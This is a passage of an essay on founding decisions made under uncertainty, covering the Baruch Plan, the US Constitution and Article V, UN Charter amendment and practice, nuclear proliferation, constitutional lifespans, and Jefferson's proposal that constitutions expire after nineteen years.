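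Bush and Conant are an exception to Gordin's pattern. They had excellent access to information and still expected a short atomic monopoly, because they thought the Soviet Union could find good uranium. They couldn't argue this openly with Groves, and his uranium purchases were so secret that few people could examine the main reason for his forecast. The disagreement lasted partly because facts that could have been known were withheld.

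Many forecasters also failed to say what they were predicting. Working out the science, running a reactor, testing one bomb and building a stockpile are years apart, and Vandenberg's two-year estimate covered only the science. Gordin notes that people who said "five years" in 1945 were still saying it in 1947 and 1949. The agreement on a number was reassuring, but it hid differences in the forecasters' reasoning and sometimes in the events they were predicting.

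The CIA's mistake is more instructive because the agency had the evidence. In December 1946 a chemical engineer in Bitterfeld, in Soviet-occupied Germany, reported that his plant was making large amounts of very pure calcium, which the Soviets could use to extract uranium metal. By January the plant was shipping thirty tons a month, while the United States made three to five tons a year. Steury says that so much calcium of that purity had no non-nuclear use. Shipping papers from July 1947 showed the calcium was going to a Soviet uranium plant, and wartime aerial photographs supported the engineer's production figures.

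Analysts calculated from the calcium that the Soviet Union could be making as much as sixty tons of uranium metal a month. But prewar geological surveys suggested that it didn't have enough ore, and the analysts believed the surveys. In June 1947 they wrote that the calcium pointed to two plutonium reactors and that the known reserves could not support a project of that size. Their worst case was a bomb in January 1950, less than five months after the actual test. Over the next year they became more confident in a later date. Their last forecast, issued five days before the test, put the most probable date in 1953.

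A correct forecast of Soviet progress might not have saved the Baruch Plan. The Bitterfeld reports came too late, beginning in the month of the final vote. Bush and Conant's warning was available throughout, and a government that believed it would have had more reason to make concessions, but also more reason to build bombs quickly or to listen to the generals who wanted to stop the Soviet programme by force. When the Soviet test removed all doubt in 1949, the United States responded by developing the far more powerful hydrogen bomb, which it tested in 1952. The two countries had been enemies for several years by 1949, so this doesn't settle what Truman would have done in 1946, but it does suggest that learning of a rival's progress can speed up a race as easily as end it.

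### The hope for denatured fuel

The Acheson–Lilienthal consultants wanted countries to run their own power stations without gaining the means to make bombs. Oppenheimer suggested "denaturing" the fuel by mixing in another isotope, a variant of the same element with a different atomic weight. The fuel would still produce power but would not explode, and the two isotopes would be hard to separate chemically because they behave almost identically. Time magazine called the idea the "heart & soul" of the plan, which proposed to distribute the treated fuel freely.

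The consultants knew denaturing was imperfect. They wrote that a country could remove the added isotope with complex installations, which would be smaller than the wartime American plants but still require great skill, and that later discoveries might make the fuel usable in a bomb. These qualifications didn't satisfy other scientists. The State Department published the plan on 28 March 1946. By 9 April, according to a press release reproduced in *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report*, public questions had led Groves to convene a group of Manhattan Project scientists to consider how much safety denaturing provided. The New York Times summed up the result the next day in the headline "Denaturing Guard on Atom Not Sure".

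Outside experts identified the problem with denaturing in less than two weeks, so the consultants could probably have learned of it before publication. A plan that didn't rely on denaturing would have been safer, but governments would have been less likely to adopt it. The Authority would have had to run power stations itself or watch national ones far more closely. Soviet officials already objected to the Authority's reach, and Baruch had reduced it.

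### What the delegates of 1787 failed to foresee

The Philadelphia delegates designed the Electoral College for a country without national parties. They expected electors in different states to scatter their votes among local favourites. Mason predicted that nineteen times in twenty no candidate would win a majority and Congress would make the final choice. But parties were naming national candidates by 1796, and the House has chosen a president only twice, in 1801 and 1825.

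The 1801 choice arose from a design fault. Each elector cast two votes for president, and the runner-up became vice-president. Once Jefferson's party was organised enough for all its electors to vote for both Jefferson and his running mate, Aaron Burr, the two men tied. The states corrected the fault by amendment in 1804. If the delegates had known that national parties would form, they would almost certainly have separated the two votes, since hardly anyone gained from leaving them together. They could have imagined such parties, because Britain had parties and Pennsylvania's politicians had already split into two organised groups.

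Slavery is a harder case. Ellsworth said in August 1787 that it would in time "not be a speck in our country". Then Eli Whitney's cotton gin, invented in 1793 to separate cotton fibre from its seeds, made the crop profitable across much of the South. The census counted about 700,000 enslaved people in 1790 and nearly four million in 1860. Nobody in Philadelphia could have predicted the gin, but Mason warned the convention that western settlers were "already calling out for slaves".

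Had the framers known all this, Ellsworth would have lost his reason for leaving slavery alone. South Carolina and Georgia would also have known how much they stood to gain from protecting it, and their delegates were already threatening to stay out of the union. The most likely result is a more bitter negotiation that might have ended with two countries. A split might have been better or worse for the people enslaved in the southern states, who would have gone on living under those states' laws either way.

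The delegates also misjudged how population would grow. Virginia then had twelve times as many people as Delaware. In the 2020 census, California had nearly seventy times as many as Wyoming, and each state still elects two senators. Madison and Wilson would have used such a figure in their speeches against equal representation in the Senate. But bargaining power had settled the question, and a larger gap would not have weakened the states that wanted the rule.

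An error about the House may have mattered more. Several southern delegates expected people to move south and west and give their region a majority there. Mason wanted the Constitution to require a regular census partly so that northerners could not keep seats their population no longer justified. But the North grew faster, and by 1860 the free states had a large majority in the House. If southerners had foreseen this, they might have fought harder to keep the two-thirds rule for shipping laws, so their mistake probably made the bargain easier to reach.

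### Dividing territory that nobody had mapped

An older treaty shows that people will agree to divide vast territory before they know what it is. Columbus returned from the Caribbean in March 1493 believing he had reached Asia. Within fifteen months, Spain and Portugal had signed the Treaty of Tordesillas, which drew a line from pole to pole 370 leagues west of the Cape Verde Islands. Spain could claim the non-Christian lands west of the line, and Portugal those east of it.

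The negotiators had no map of the region and didn't specify which of the islands to measure from. They agreed to send ships to fix the line within ten months, but the joint voyage never took place. The eastern part of South America turned out to lie on Portugal's side, which is why Brazilians speak Portuguese. The negotiators also didn't specify where the two shares met on the far side of the world. Both kingdoms later claimed the Moluccas, spice islands in what is now Indonesia, and in 1529 Portugal paid Spain 350,000 ducats to give up its claim.

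Portugal had insisted on moving the line west of the one the Pope had proposed, and some historians suspect that its sailors already knew of land there. If they did, Portugal withheld a fact that would have changed the treaty. Otherwise, both kingdoms were guessing, which probably made it easier to settle. A Spanish king who knew the shape of Brazil would hardly have accepted that line. Neither kingdom asked the people living there, who knew the land best.

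### Can ignorance help?

The philosopher John Rawls made ignorance a test of fairness in *A Theory of Justice* (1971). He asked which principles people would choose from behind a "veil of ignorance", without knowing their own class, talents or beliefs. People who don't know whether they are rich or strong have no reason to favour those who are. This is a thought experiment, since real framers know who they are.

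Geoffrey Brennan and James Buchanan argue in *The Reason of Rules* (1985) that lasting rules create some of the same effect in practice. A voter knows how this year's tax will affect her, but can't tell how a general rule about taxation will affect her over forty years. The longer and more widely a rule will apply, the harder it is for anyone to tailor it to their own interests, and the easier it is to agree on a fair one. On this view, framers who wait for better forecasts may lose their best chance of agreeing on fair rules.

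Suppose two governments can either share control of a new technology or race for it. Sharing is worth 6 to each, while in a race the winner gets 10 and the loser nothing. A government with a probability *p* of winning expects 10*p* from the race, so it prefers to share if *p* is below 0.6. If both governments think their chances are even, both will share. If a reliable forecast then gives one of them a 0.8 chance, that government expects 8 from racing and will no longer agree to share.

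But each government might instead believe it has a 0.7 chance of winning. Both would then refuse to share, although they can't both be right. An accurate forecast of even chances would make them willing to negotiate again. Ignorance therefore helps only when people know they are ignorant. Zaidi and Dafoe report that in 1946 American officials expected to stay ahead for decades, while Stalin thought he could catch up or compensate with larger conventional forces. Better forecasts would have reduced American confidence and increased his.

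In Philadelphia, the delegates could predict how some decisions would affect them, but not others. Mason urged them to consider every class of people, because within a few years their own descendants would be among the poorest. Delegates could reason this way about offices that nobody yet held, but not about the Senate, because they already knew which states were small, such as Delaware. At San Francisco there was little such uncertainty, since the Charter named the five states that would have a veto. If it had instead given the permanent seats to the five strongest states in each generation, Britain and France might have thought harder about how much a veto should cover.

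Rawls's argument supports only ignorance of one's own position. The people behind his veil still know general facts about economics, psychology and society. By that standard, the Acheson–Lilienthal consultants should have known whether denaturing worked, and it would have helped if neither the American nor the Soviet government had known who would be ahead in 1950. Unfortunately, the same information often reveals both general facts and a party's own position. Truman would have learned from a forecast of the first Soviet bomb both how urgently the world needed control and how long he could do without it.

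### What better analysis could have supplied

Forecasting tools, including AI systems, could have helped most where the evidence already existed. The CIA's analysts had a calcium estimate and an ore estimate that couldn't both be right. A system that read every report could have traced the low ore estimate to old surveys and worked out what would follow if they were wrong. It could also have made each forecaster define "a bomb" and recorded how often the "five years" forecast had shifted. But the analysts noticed the contradiction and chose the evidence they were used to trusting, and a tool that gave geological evidence as much weight as they did would have made the same choice.

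Such a tool might also have helped the consultants with denaturing, since secrecy limited whom they could ask before publication. For the delegates of 1787, it could have simulated thousands of elections in which electors coordinated their votes, and a tie like the one between Jefferson and Burr would soon have appeared. It could also have worked out how unequal the states might become as the country expanded. The cotton gin would have been harder to predict. A good analyst might have noticed that British mill owners wanted more cotton and that cleaning it by hand was slow, but would still have had to guess whether and when anyone would solve the problem.

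The San Francisco delegates didn't know about the bomb, and Truman's planners didn't know how many bombs the United States had. Someone had to disclose these facts to them, because they couldn't have learned them through analysis. Gordin sees a similar difficulty in forecasting AGI today, when companies rather than generals hold the private information and forecasters often don't specify what they mean by AGI. Even with excellent tools, an outside forecaster would lack the information that companies keep private.

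Even disclosed facts may not persuade a rival, who can object that the other side chose what to release, as the Soviet member of the UN's Atomic Energy Commission did in 1946. A forecast from one government's AI system would meet the same objection unless the other government could check the data and the system. The most important unknown in 1946 was how likely each side was to keep its word through years of gradual disarmament. Nobody could have found this out, because it depended partly on decisions that Truman and Stalin had not yet made.

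## Which founding decisions locked in, and how?

Within seventeen years, the states had fixed one of the framers' mistakes, the voting rule that produced the tie between Jefferson and Burr. But they have never changed the rule that gives each state two senators, although critics have complained about it since 1787. The difference depends on what people must do to change each rule and who would lose by the change, and has little to do with which rule was worse.

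Decisions in the three cases locked in through four mechanisms. A rule can protect itself by also covering changes to itself, as the clause in the cottage agreement did. The people who benefit from a rule can have enough votes to block any change to it, even if the text gives it no special protection. A practice that no text requires can become a fixed custom once everyone has planned around it. Finally, framers can permanently lose a chance they did not take, because other people build on what happened instead. Most decisions that lasted relied on more than one of these mechanisms.

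### Article V

Under Article V of the Constitution, two-thirds of each house of Congress can propose an amendment, and three-fourths of the states must then ratify it. Two-thirds of the state legislatures can also require Congress to call a convention for proposing amendments, but they never have. According to *Article V Amending the Constitution* (2022), in the official commentary Constitution Annotated, Congress has proposed thirty-three amendments and the states have ratified twenty-seven, including the ten in the Bill of Rights.

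The framers wanted amendments to be easier than under the Articles of Confederation. On 10 September 1787, Sherman moved that all the states would have to ratify any amendment Congress proposed, which would have restored the old unanimity rule, but Wilson had the figure changed to three-fourths. In *Federalist* No. 43, Madison wrote that the resulting procedure guarded equally against making the Constitution too changeable and against perpetuating its "discovered faults".

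An amendment needs ratification by thirty-eight of the fifty states, so thirteen can block it even if all the others want it. In July 2025 the thirteen smallest states, from Wyoming up to Nebraska, had 15.1 million of the country's 341.8 million people, or 4.4 per cent, according to census figures that the Rhode Island Department of Labor and Training (2026) republishes. When the country had thirteen states, four could block an amendment, and the four smallest had about 9 per cent of the population in the 1790 census. The wording of Article V has not changed, but the smallest share of the population whose states can block an amendment has roughly halved.

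Those thirteen states would rarely act together, since they include liberal Vermont and Hawaii as well as conservative Wyoming and the Dakotas. In practice, the obstacle is usually a political party. Ratification needs the approval of both chambers of a state's legislature (Nebraska has only one), so a party can block an amendment by controlling a single chamber in each of thirteen states. Both main parties control at least one chamber in far more states than that, so either can defeat anything the other proposes.

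The Constitution cannot be amended to take away a state's equal vote in the Senate without that state's consent. On 15 September, two days before the convention ended, Sherman said he feared that three-fourths of the states might abolish a particular state or take away its equality in the Senate. The delegates rejected his first remedy, which would also have protected each state's internal affairs, and he then moved to delete Article V, which sets out how to amend the Constitution. Morris proposed a narrower clause that protected only the equal vote. Madison recorded that the delegates accepted it without debate because of "the circulating murmurs of the small States".

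Scholars have looked for ways around this clause, such as amending the Constitution twice, first to repeal the protection and then to change the Senate. The clause doesn't explicitly prohibit its own repeal, so it is less secure than the cottage agreement. Constitution Annotated rejects this approach because a state would still lose its equal vote without consenting.

The dispute has little practical importance, because the ordinary rule already protects the small states. Distributing Senate seats by population would give more influence to the seventeen states with above-average populations and less to the other thirty-three. At least twenty-one of those thirty-three would have to ratify an amendment to do this. The special clause would matter only if that many agreed and a few others still refused.

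### What Americans did manage to change

Slavery had a similar defence. The ban on amendments affecting the slave trade expired in 1808, but slave states could still block amendments. The fifteen states that allowed slavery in 1860 together could have blocked an abolition amendment in any union of fewer than sixty states, and the country has only fifty today. In March 1861, hoping to stop secession, Congress proposed an amendment that would have permanently barred later amendments from interfering with slavery in the states. Only a few states ratified it before the Civil War made it irrelevant.

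The Thirteenth Amendment abolished slavery in December 1865, after the Civil War had killed more than 600,000 soldiers. Ratification required twenty-seven of the thirty-six states. Eight of the first twenty-seven to ratify were defeated southern states, whose new governments needed federal approval. The states followed the procedure in Article V, but the amendment would have failed if the Union army had not won.

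Peaceful amendments have succeeded when they did not take power from a group of states large enough to stop them. The Twelfth Amendment separated the votes for president and vice-president. The Seventeenth, in 1913, let voters elect senators, whom state legislatures had chosen until then. Many of the legislatures that had to ratify it had already handed the choice to voters in practice, and some had applied for a convention on the subject. The amendment also left every state, large or small, with two senators.

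The Electoral College has been harder to reform. Members of Congress have introduced more than 700 proposals to change or abolish it, according to the National Archives' *Electoral College*. The House of Representatives voted 338 to 70 for direct election in 1969, but senators, mostly from southern and small states, blocked the proposal with a filibuster the next year.

Custom has still changed the Electoral College a great deal. The Constitution lets each legislature decide how to appoint its state's electors, and several states at first chose them by district. Before the 1800 election, Virginia switched to giving all its electors to the statewide winner, to help Jefferson. Other states followed, because the leading party in a state that divided its electors lost some to its rivals, while those rivals kept every elector in the winner-take-all states they led. By 1836 nearly every state had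 adopted winner-take-all, and all but Maine and Nebraska use it now. No state has much reason to abandon it alone, so a practice the framers never required has lasted almost two centuries.

States may soon use the same freedom to get around the Electoral College without an amendment. Under the National Popular Vote Interstate Compact, member states agree to give their electors to the winner of the national popular vote once enough states have joined to decide an election. The campaign behind it, National Popular Vote (2026), counts eighteen states and the District of Columbia as members, with 222 of the 270 electoral votes needed. Democrats have run all eighteen states, according to PBS News' *Farewell to the electoral college?* (2026). In November 2026 they also won full control of government in Pennsylvania, Michigan, Arizona, Wisconsin and Nevada, which together have 61 electoral votes.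 The compact would reach 270 if Pennsylvania, Michigan and any two of the other three joined.

The compact avoids the Article V amendment process, but it would be easier to undo than an amendment. It rests on ordinary state laws, so a new majority in one large state could withdraw that state. Opponents are also likely to argue in court that the compact needs the consent of Congress.

### Amending the UN Charter

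Article 108 of the UN Charter requires two-thirds of the General Assembly to adopt an amendment and two-thirds of the members to ratify it, including all five permanent members of the Security Council. France alone could therefore block an amendment that the other 192 members wanted. Each permanent member can block any amendment that would remove its Security Council veto or its power to block amendments.

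Members have amended the Charter only three times. They have made changes of at least equal importance without amending it.

| Change | Date | Route |
|---|---|---|
| Security Council grows from 11 members to 15, and the Economic and Social Council from 18 to 27 | In force 1965 | Amendment |
| Rule for calling a review conference adjusts to the larger Security Council | In force 1968 | Amendment |
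| Economic and Social Council grows from 27 members to 54 | In force 1973 | Amendment |
| A permanent member's abstention does not block a decision | From 1946 | Security Council practice |
| General Assembly can recommend action, including force, when a veto stops the Security Council | 1950 | Assembly resolution |
| The government in Beijing takes China's seat from the one in Taiwan | 1971 | Assembly resolution |
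| Russia takes the Soviet Union's seat | 1991 | A letter that no member challenged |

The first of these amendments, which enlarged the Security Council, passed the Assembly in 1963. Sharei recounts that China, whose seat the government in Taiwan then held, was the only permanent member to vote for it. France and the Soviet Union voted against it, and the United States and Britain abstained. All five nevertheless ratified it within twenty months, and the US Senate approved it by 71 votes to none. The UN's membership had more than doubled since 1945, and none of the five wanted to be the only one obstructing the new members.

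Sharei, who wants a conference to review the whole Charter, concludes that early opposition from permanent members need not be final. That is true, but the enlargement took little power from them. The new seats were temporary and came without a veto. The amendment raised the number of votes needed for a decision from seven to nine, which gave the elected members somewhat more collective influence, but each permanent member could still block a decision alone. The episode is evidence that the permanent members will accept additional members, but it is much weaker evidence about whether they would give up a veto.

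### Changes without an amendment

Article 27 of the UN Charter requires the "concurring votes" of the permanent members, and a first-time reader would probably conclude that an abstention blocks a decision. In April 1946 the Soviet delegate abstained on a resolution about Spain, and the Security Council treated it as passed. Other permanent members later did the same, and in 1971 the International Court of Justice accepted the practice as settled. The practice survived because it suited the permanent members, who could have stopped it. They could now express disapproval without being blamed for a veto, and they could still vote no.

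The practice soon worked against the Soviet Union, which was boycotting the Council in 1950 because the government in Taiwan still held China's seat. When North Korea invaded the South that June, the Council treated the Soviet absence like an abstention and called on members to help defend South Korea. The Soviet delegate returned in August and began using the veto again.

The United States then turned to the General Assembly, where it had a comfortable majority. The "Uniting for Peace" resolution of November 1950 lets the Assembly take up a matter at once when disagreement among the permanent members prevents the Council from acting. The Assembly can then recommend action by members, including the use of armed force. Any seven members of the Council, now nine, can call an emergency session, and the permanent members cannot veto the call because it is procedural. But the Assembly's recommendations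 are not binding on states, unlike the Council's decisions on enforcement.

The first emergency session under the resolution met in 1956, after Britain and France vetoed Council resolutions on their invasion of Egypt. The Assembly called for a ceasefire and sent a peacekeeping force, though economic pressure from the United States, their ally, probably did more to make them leave. In 2022 the Council used the same procedure to refer the invasion of Ukraine to the Assembly over Russia's objection. The Assembly condemned the invasion, but the war went on. The procedure let members act despite a veto, but it gave them no power to compel anyone.

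In both changes of seat, governments avoided amending the Charter under Article 108 by treating the matter as a question of who represented an existing member. In October 1971 the Assembly decided by 76 votes to 35 that the government in Beijing was China's only lawful representative. In December 1991 Boris Yeltsin, the Russian president, informed the Secretary-General that Russia would continue the Soviet Union's membership, and no member challenged this at the time. Article 23 still lists the "Republic of China" and the "Union of Soviet Socialist Republics" as permanent members. Governments changed who held two of the permanent seats, but the number of permanent seats has stayed at five.

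### How early use widened the veto

Custom also extended the veto further into everyday business. The Soviet Union cast the first veto in February 1946 because it considered a resolution on the withdrawal of British and French troops from Syria and Lebanon too weak. It soon used vetoes to keep out new members, including Ireland, Portugal and Italy, although admitting them posed no threat of war. The western powers kept out Soviet-backed applicants in turn, and dozens of countries waited until a bargain in 1955 let in sixteen at once.

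In 1948 the Council considered setting up a subcommittee to hear evidence about the communist takeover of Czechoslovakia. The Soviet delegate vetoed a ruling that the proposal was procedural and then vetoed the proposal itself. The sponsors' statement of June 1945 had allowed for this double veto. The permanent members also came to use the veto over the choice of Secretary-General, who runs the organisation.

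The United States did not cast its first veto until 1970, because it could usually find enough friendly members to defeat a proposal by ordinary voting. Van der Merwe and Hadshar are therefore wrong to say that the United States, like the Soviet Union, used the veto on matters other than war and peace within a couple of years of the UN's founding.

That changed as former colonies joined and the American majority disappeared. By the end of 2025, the United States had cast 94 of the 320 vetoes and the Soviet Union and Russia 155, according to Sharei. The broad veto that American negotiators had accepted in 1945 became more useful to the United States once it had less support on the Council, so the country had a new reason to keep it.

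Governments that dislike this custom now have to ask the permanent members to restrain themselves. France and Mexico have proposed that all five voluntarily hold back the veto in cases of mass atrocity, and Sharei counts 118 states in support. France is the only permanent member that has committed to holding back its veto in such cases.

### The arms race after the Baruch Plan

The Baruch Plan was never adopted, so there was no text to amend, but its failure has been about as hard to reverse as anything in the Charter. According to Zaidi and Dafoe, the number of atomic bombs in the world was below 20 in 1947, passed 100 in 1949, the year of the first Soviet test, and exceeded 10,000 by 1959, many of them hydrogen bombs. On average, the total doubled at least every sixteen months. Britain tested a bomb in 1952, France in 1960 and China in 1964.

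Each increase in the number of weapons made the original plan for international control harder to revive. In 1946 inspectors would have had to account for a handful of bombs and the plants that made them. In 1959 inspectors who found 99 per cent of 10,000 weapons would have missed a hundred, so a country that gave up its own weapons would have needed far more confidence in the inspectors than anyone had in 1946. By 1959 armies had also built their war plans around the bomb, and American allies in Europe were relying on it for protection.

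The system that came later was much weaker than international control. President Dwight Eisenhower proposed an atomic agency in 1953, and the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) began work in 1957. Governments and companies, not the agency, own the world's uranium mines and run its reactors. The agency's inspectors check that nobody diverts the material to weapons. Lilienthal's consultants had considered an arrangement much like this in 1946 and rejected it as unsafe.

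Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which opened for signature in 1968, most countries promise never to acquire nuclear weapons and accept IAEA inspections. The treaty exempts the five states that had exploded a nuclear device before 1967 (the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France and China). These five promise to negotiate in good faith towards disarmament, but the treaty sets no deadline. Any amendment needs the approval of all five, so each of them can block a change to the exemption they gained by testing early. India, Israel and Pakistan never joined. North Korea withdrew in 2003 and tested a bomb in 2006.

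The arrangement has still limited the spread of nuclear weapons. Only nine states have them today, when many officials in the 1960s expected dozens to get them. The world's stock also fell from about 70,000 warheads in the mid-1980s to roughly 12,000, and South Africa dismantled its small arsenal completely. So the size of the arsenals was never locked in, but the main powers have kept their nuclear weapons.

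It is uncertain how much of this to blame on the failure of 1946. The talks that year may never have had a chance of producing an agreement, though Bohr's approach to Roosevelt in 1944 might have had one. But even if no agreement was ever possible, the world could not go back to having seven bombs once it had thousands.

### How long do constitutions usually last?

Most national constitutions last for far less time than the American Constitution or the UN Charter has. *The Lifespan of Written Constitutions* (Elkins, Ginsburg and Melton, 2007) covers the constitutions of every independent state from 1789 to 2006, except Britain, which has no single text. Of the 792 constitutions, countries had replaced 518 and suspended another 82, leaving 192 in force. The average lifespan was seventeen years. Half had ended by eighteen years, about 7 per cent did not last two years, and only 19 per cent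 could be expected to last fifty.

Lifespans ranged by region from about ten years in Africa to thirty-two in Western Europe. They also became shorter over time, averaging twenty-one years up to the First World War and twelve afterwards. *The Endurance of National Constitutions*, a later book by Elkins, Ginsburg and Melton, gives a slightly different overall figure, a median of nineteen years. The paper found that the risk of replacement peaked at around ten years and again at thirty-five, but *Are Constitutions like Marriage?*, on the Blog of the International Journal of Constitutional Law, reports results from the finished book with a single peak at fifteen. The short average lifespan is therefore better established than the exact pattern of risk.

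Wars, coups and changes of regime often ended constitutions, but design also affected how long they lasted. Elkins and colleagues estimated how easy each constitution was to amend, based on procedures such as the size of the majority required and the number of bodies that had to agree. A constitution one standard deviation easier to amend than average had a 70 per cent chance of lasting fifty years, compared with 13 per cent for one that was harder to amend by the same margin.

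Their explanation is that leaders who cannot amend a constitution will replace it. In the 1990s the presidents of Brazil and Argentina wanted second terms and got them by amendment, so their constitutions survived. Hugo Chávez of Venezuela faced a hostile legislature and replaced the constitution in 1999. The Articles of Confederation, which lasted eight years, also fit this pattern.

The size of the effect is uncertain, because countries where politicians trust each other may both choose easier amendment rules and keep their constitutions longer. Statistical controls can't fully separate the effect of trust from the effect of the rules. Ginsburg and Melton themselves later described measuring flexibility as "a deceptively difficult enterprise". But the general point fits the American and UN cases, where people who could not amend the text found ways around it. Courts have done much of this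 in the United States. Most countries still usually change their constitutions by amendment. The Comparative Constitutions Project's latest update, *Chronology of Constitutional Events v6 Out Now!*, extends the data to 2025 and adds seventy-four amendments but only four new constitutions.

This makes entrenchment riskier for framers than it looks. A rule that nobody can lawfully change lasts only as long as the people who dislike it lack the power to abandon the whole document. The small states kept their equal Senate votes because the large states have never had a realistic option of leaving the union to escape them. It is harder to say whether people could abandon founding rules that AI systems enforced.

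### Studying only the survivors

Survivor bias is the mistake of drawing conclusions only from the cases that lasted. Suppose a hundred assemblies write constitutions in secret and five of the texts last two centuries. A historian who studies only those five may conclude that secrecy makes constitutions last, even though the other ninety-five were also written in secret.

Most constitutions written around the same time as the American one did not last. Ginsburg and Melton (2014), in *Norway's Enduring Constitution*, count thirty-seven that independent states wrote between 1789 and 1814, of which only the American and the Norwegian survive. France had reached its seventh by the end of that period. They also report that only fourteen of more than 900 constitutions had lasted a hundred years, but this exaggerates the failure rate because many of the 900 were too recent to have lasted that long.

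Someone who knew only the American constitution might recommend rigid amendment rules, but Norway's has also survived, with flexible ones. It looked at least as fragile as the American one, because a hurried assembly wrote it in 1814 while Swedish troops were on their way to claim the country. One parliament can propose an amendment, and a later one, after an election, can adopt it by a two-thirds vote. Norwegians have amended their constitution 316 times, turning a monarchy in which few people could vote into a parliamentary democracy. The larger sample favours Norway's approach and makes the United States look like an exception.

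The same bias affects which decisions people remember from a founding. The states' equal representation in the Senate is famous because people still argue about it. Hardly anyone discusses the framers' expectation that presidential electors would use their own judgement, because it failed within a few elections. Anyone who lists only the famous decisions will overestimate how much founders control the future.

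Counting replaced constitutions can understate lock-in, because parts of a text often survive its replacement. Elkins and colleagues compared constitutions on ninety-two features and found a correlation of 0.53 between a new constitution and the one it replaced, where 1 would mean a perfect match. After an ordinary amendment, the correlation was 0.98. Equal votes for the states survived this way. The Continental Congress adopted them in 1774, partly because it had no reliable figures for the colonies' populations, and the Articles of Confederation kept them. When the Philadelphia delegates replaced the Articles, the small states kept equal votes in the Senate.

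## Can founding rules be written to expire or be reopened?

Amendments to the US Constitution need ratification by thirty-eight states, and amendments to the UN Charter need ratification by all five permanent members of the Security Council. A rule with an expiry date avoids that obstacle because it ends unless people renew it. Two years after the Philadelphia convention, Jefferson proposed an expiry date for every constitution and every law.

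### Jefferson's nineteen years

Jefferson wrote to Madison from Paris on 6 September 1789, while the French were drafting a constitution. The letter, *Thomas Jefferson to James Madison*, starts from the principle that "the earth belongs in usufruct to the living". Usufruct is the right to use property without owning it or using it up. Jefferson reasoned that if people could leave their debts to the next generation, the dead would in effect own the land. He thought that if Louis XV and his contemporaries had borrowed from Genoa to "eat, drink, and be merry", and had put off all the interest for nineteen years, their successors would owe nothing.

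To work out how long people can bind themselves, he first imagined a generation that turned 21 on the same day and died together 34 years later. They could take on a 34-year debt on their first day as adults, a 33-year debt a year later, and so on. Real generations overlap, so he then asked how long it takes for a majority of the adults who agreed to something to die. He used the French naturalist Buffon's table of 23,994 deaths to imagine a country with that many births a year, where people died at the ages in the table. It would always have 617,703 inhabitants, 348,417 of them over 21. Half of those adults would be dead in eighteen years and eight months, which he rounded to nineteen years. People who had never agreed would then make up half the adult population, since its size stays the same.

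With today's life expectancy, the same method gives about thirty years. Jefferson's figure happens to match the median lifespan that Elkins, Ginsburg and Melton found for national constitutions, though wars and coups ended many of them.

Jefferson concluded that enforcing a constitution for longer than nineteen years was "an act of force, and not of right". He argued that the power to repeal a law does not leave people as free as an expiry date would, because majorities cannot always get their way. Representation is unequal, factions capture assemblies and bribery corrupts them, so he thought a law that expires is easier to control than one that somebody has to repeal.

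Madison replied in *James Madison to Thomas Jefferson* on 4 February 1790. He doubted that a government revised so often would keep the respect people give to old institutions, which he thought even the best government needed. Scheduled revisions might create factions, and if people failed to agree on a new constitution in time, they would have no government. He also pointed out that each generation inherits improvements as well as debts. Borrowing to repel an invasion also benefits people not yet born, and nineteen years might be too short to repay the debt. If ordinary laws expired too, most property rights would expire with them, and property would lose value as the expiry date approached.

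Madison also argued that the obstacles Jefferson saw to repealing a law could prevent its renewal. If two parties each control one chamber of a legislature, either can block the repeal of a permanent law that most voters oppose, or the renewal of an expiring law that most voters want. An expiry date therefore reduces the risk of being stuck with a bad rule but increases the risk of having no rule.

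Madison preferred to assume that people who don't object to a constitution have consented to it. This is unconvincing where objecting achieves nothing, as with the states' equal votes in the Senate. But as Madison pointed out to Jefferson, majority rule is hard to justify without tacit consent. Young people never agreed to it either, so each of them would have to accept it expressly before a majority's decision could bind them.

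Fourteen American states have adopted a much weaker version of Jefferson's idea. They ask voters every ten, sixteen or twenty years whether to call a constitutional convention, and if voters decline, the existing constitution stays in force. Between 1985 and 2024 no such vote produced a convention. Voters may have been satisfied with their constitutions or may have feared what a convention would do.

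### The slave trade after 1808

The federal Constitution gave one of its clauses an end date. The clause barred Congress from banning the import of slaves before 1808. The Committee of Detail had wanted to make this protection permanent. Lloyd and Martinez, in *The Slave Trade Clause*, point out that it covered only the existing states, so Congress could immediately restrict the trade into territories and new states. They also stress that nothing guaranteed a ban in 1808.

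When a privilege is due to end on a fixed date, the people about to lose it know how long they have left to exploit it. By 1803 every state had stopped importing slaves. That year the United States bought the Louisiana Territory, which promised a large new market, and South Carolina then reopened its trade (Morgan, 2025, *Final Controversies over the US Slave Trade, 1803–1807*). Traders knew they had about four years. The Equal Justice Initiative estimates that they brought more than 40,000 Africans to Charleston between 1803 and 1807, while the Lowcountry Digital History Initiative's *African Passages, Lowcountry Adaptations* puts the number at about 70,000 from 1804.

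In December 1806 Jefferson, by then president, congratulated Congress on the approaching date. On 2 March 1807 he signed a ban on importing slaves, which took effect on 1 January 1808, the first day the Constitution allowed. Morgan finds that the ban came about without significant pressure from abolitionists. Opinion had turned against the trade, but interests had changed too. According to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Act Prohibiting the Importation of Slaves*, Virginia was by then selling slaves to other southern states, and many slaveholders saw a ban as a way to remove foreign competition and raise the value of the people they owned.

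The expiry only removed South Carolina's constitutional protection for importing enslaved people. Banning the imports still required an ordinary majority in Congress, which existed by 1807. The Constitution set no end date for slavery itself, which kept growing until the Civil War.

### The UN review conference

At the San Francisco conference, smaller states objected that the great powers' veto would also cover amendments to the Charter. Time reported in 1945 that the best they could get was a provision for a future convention under rules that protected the great powers' control. This became Article 109.

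Under *Chapter XVIII* of the United Nations Charter, two-thirds of the General Assembly and any nine members of the Security Council (originally seven) can call a conference to review the whole Charter, and no permanent member can veto the call. Each state has one vote at the conference, which can recommend changes by a two-thirds majority. But the changes need the same ratification as any amendment under Article 108, so a single permanent member can still block them.

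The Charter made it easier to call a review conference in 1955. If governments had not held one by then, the proposal would automatically go on the Assembly's agenda, and would need only a simple majority there and any seven votes in the Council. Time predicted that if the great powers were still as big and thought the same way, "amendment will be as difficult in 1955 as in 1945".

The State Department's *Position Paper Prepared in the Bureau of International Organization Affairs* shows that governments had little enthusiasm for a conference to review the Charter when the time came. The United States wanted to agree in principle to hold one but leave the date open, and it ruled out 1956 because of the election that year. Britain and France were the most reluctant outside the Soviet bloc, and few states strongly demanded a conference. Most expected the Soviet Union to refuse to ratify any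 change to the veto. Many also blamed the UN's weaknesses on its members' policies rather than the Charter, so they doubted a review would help.

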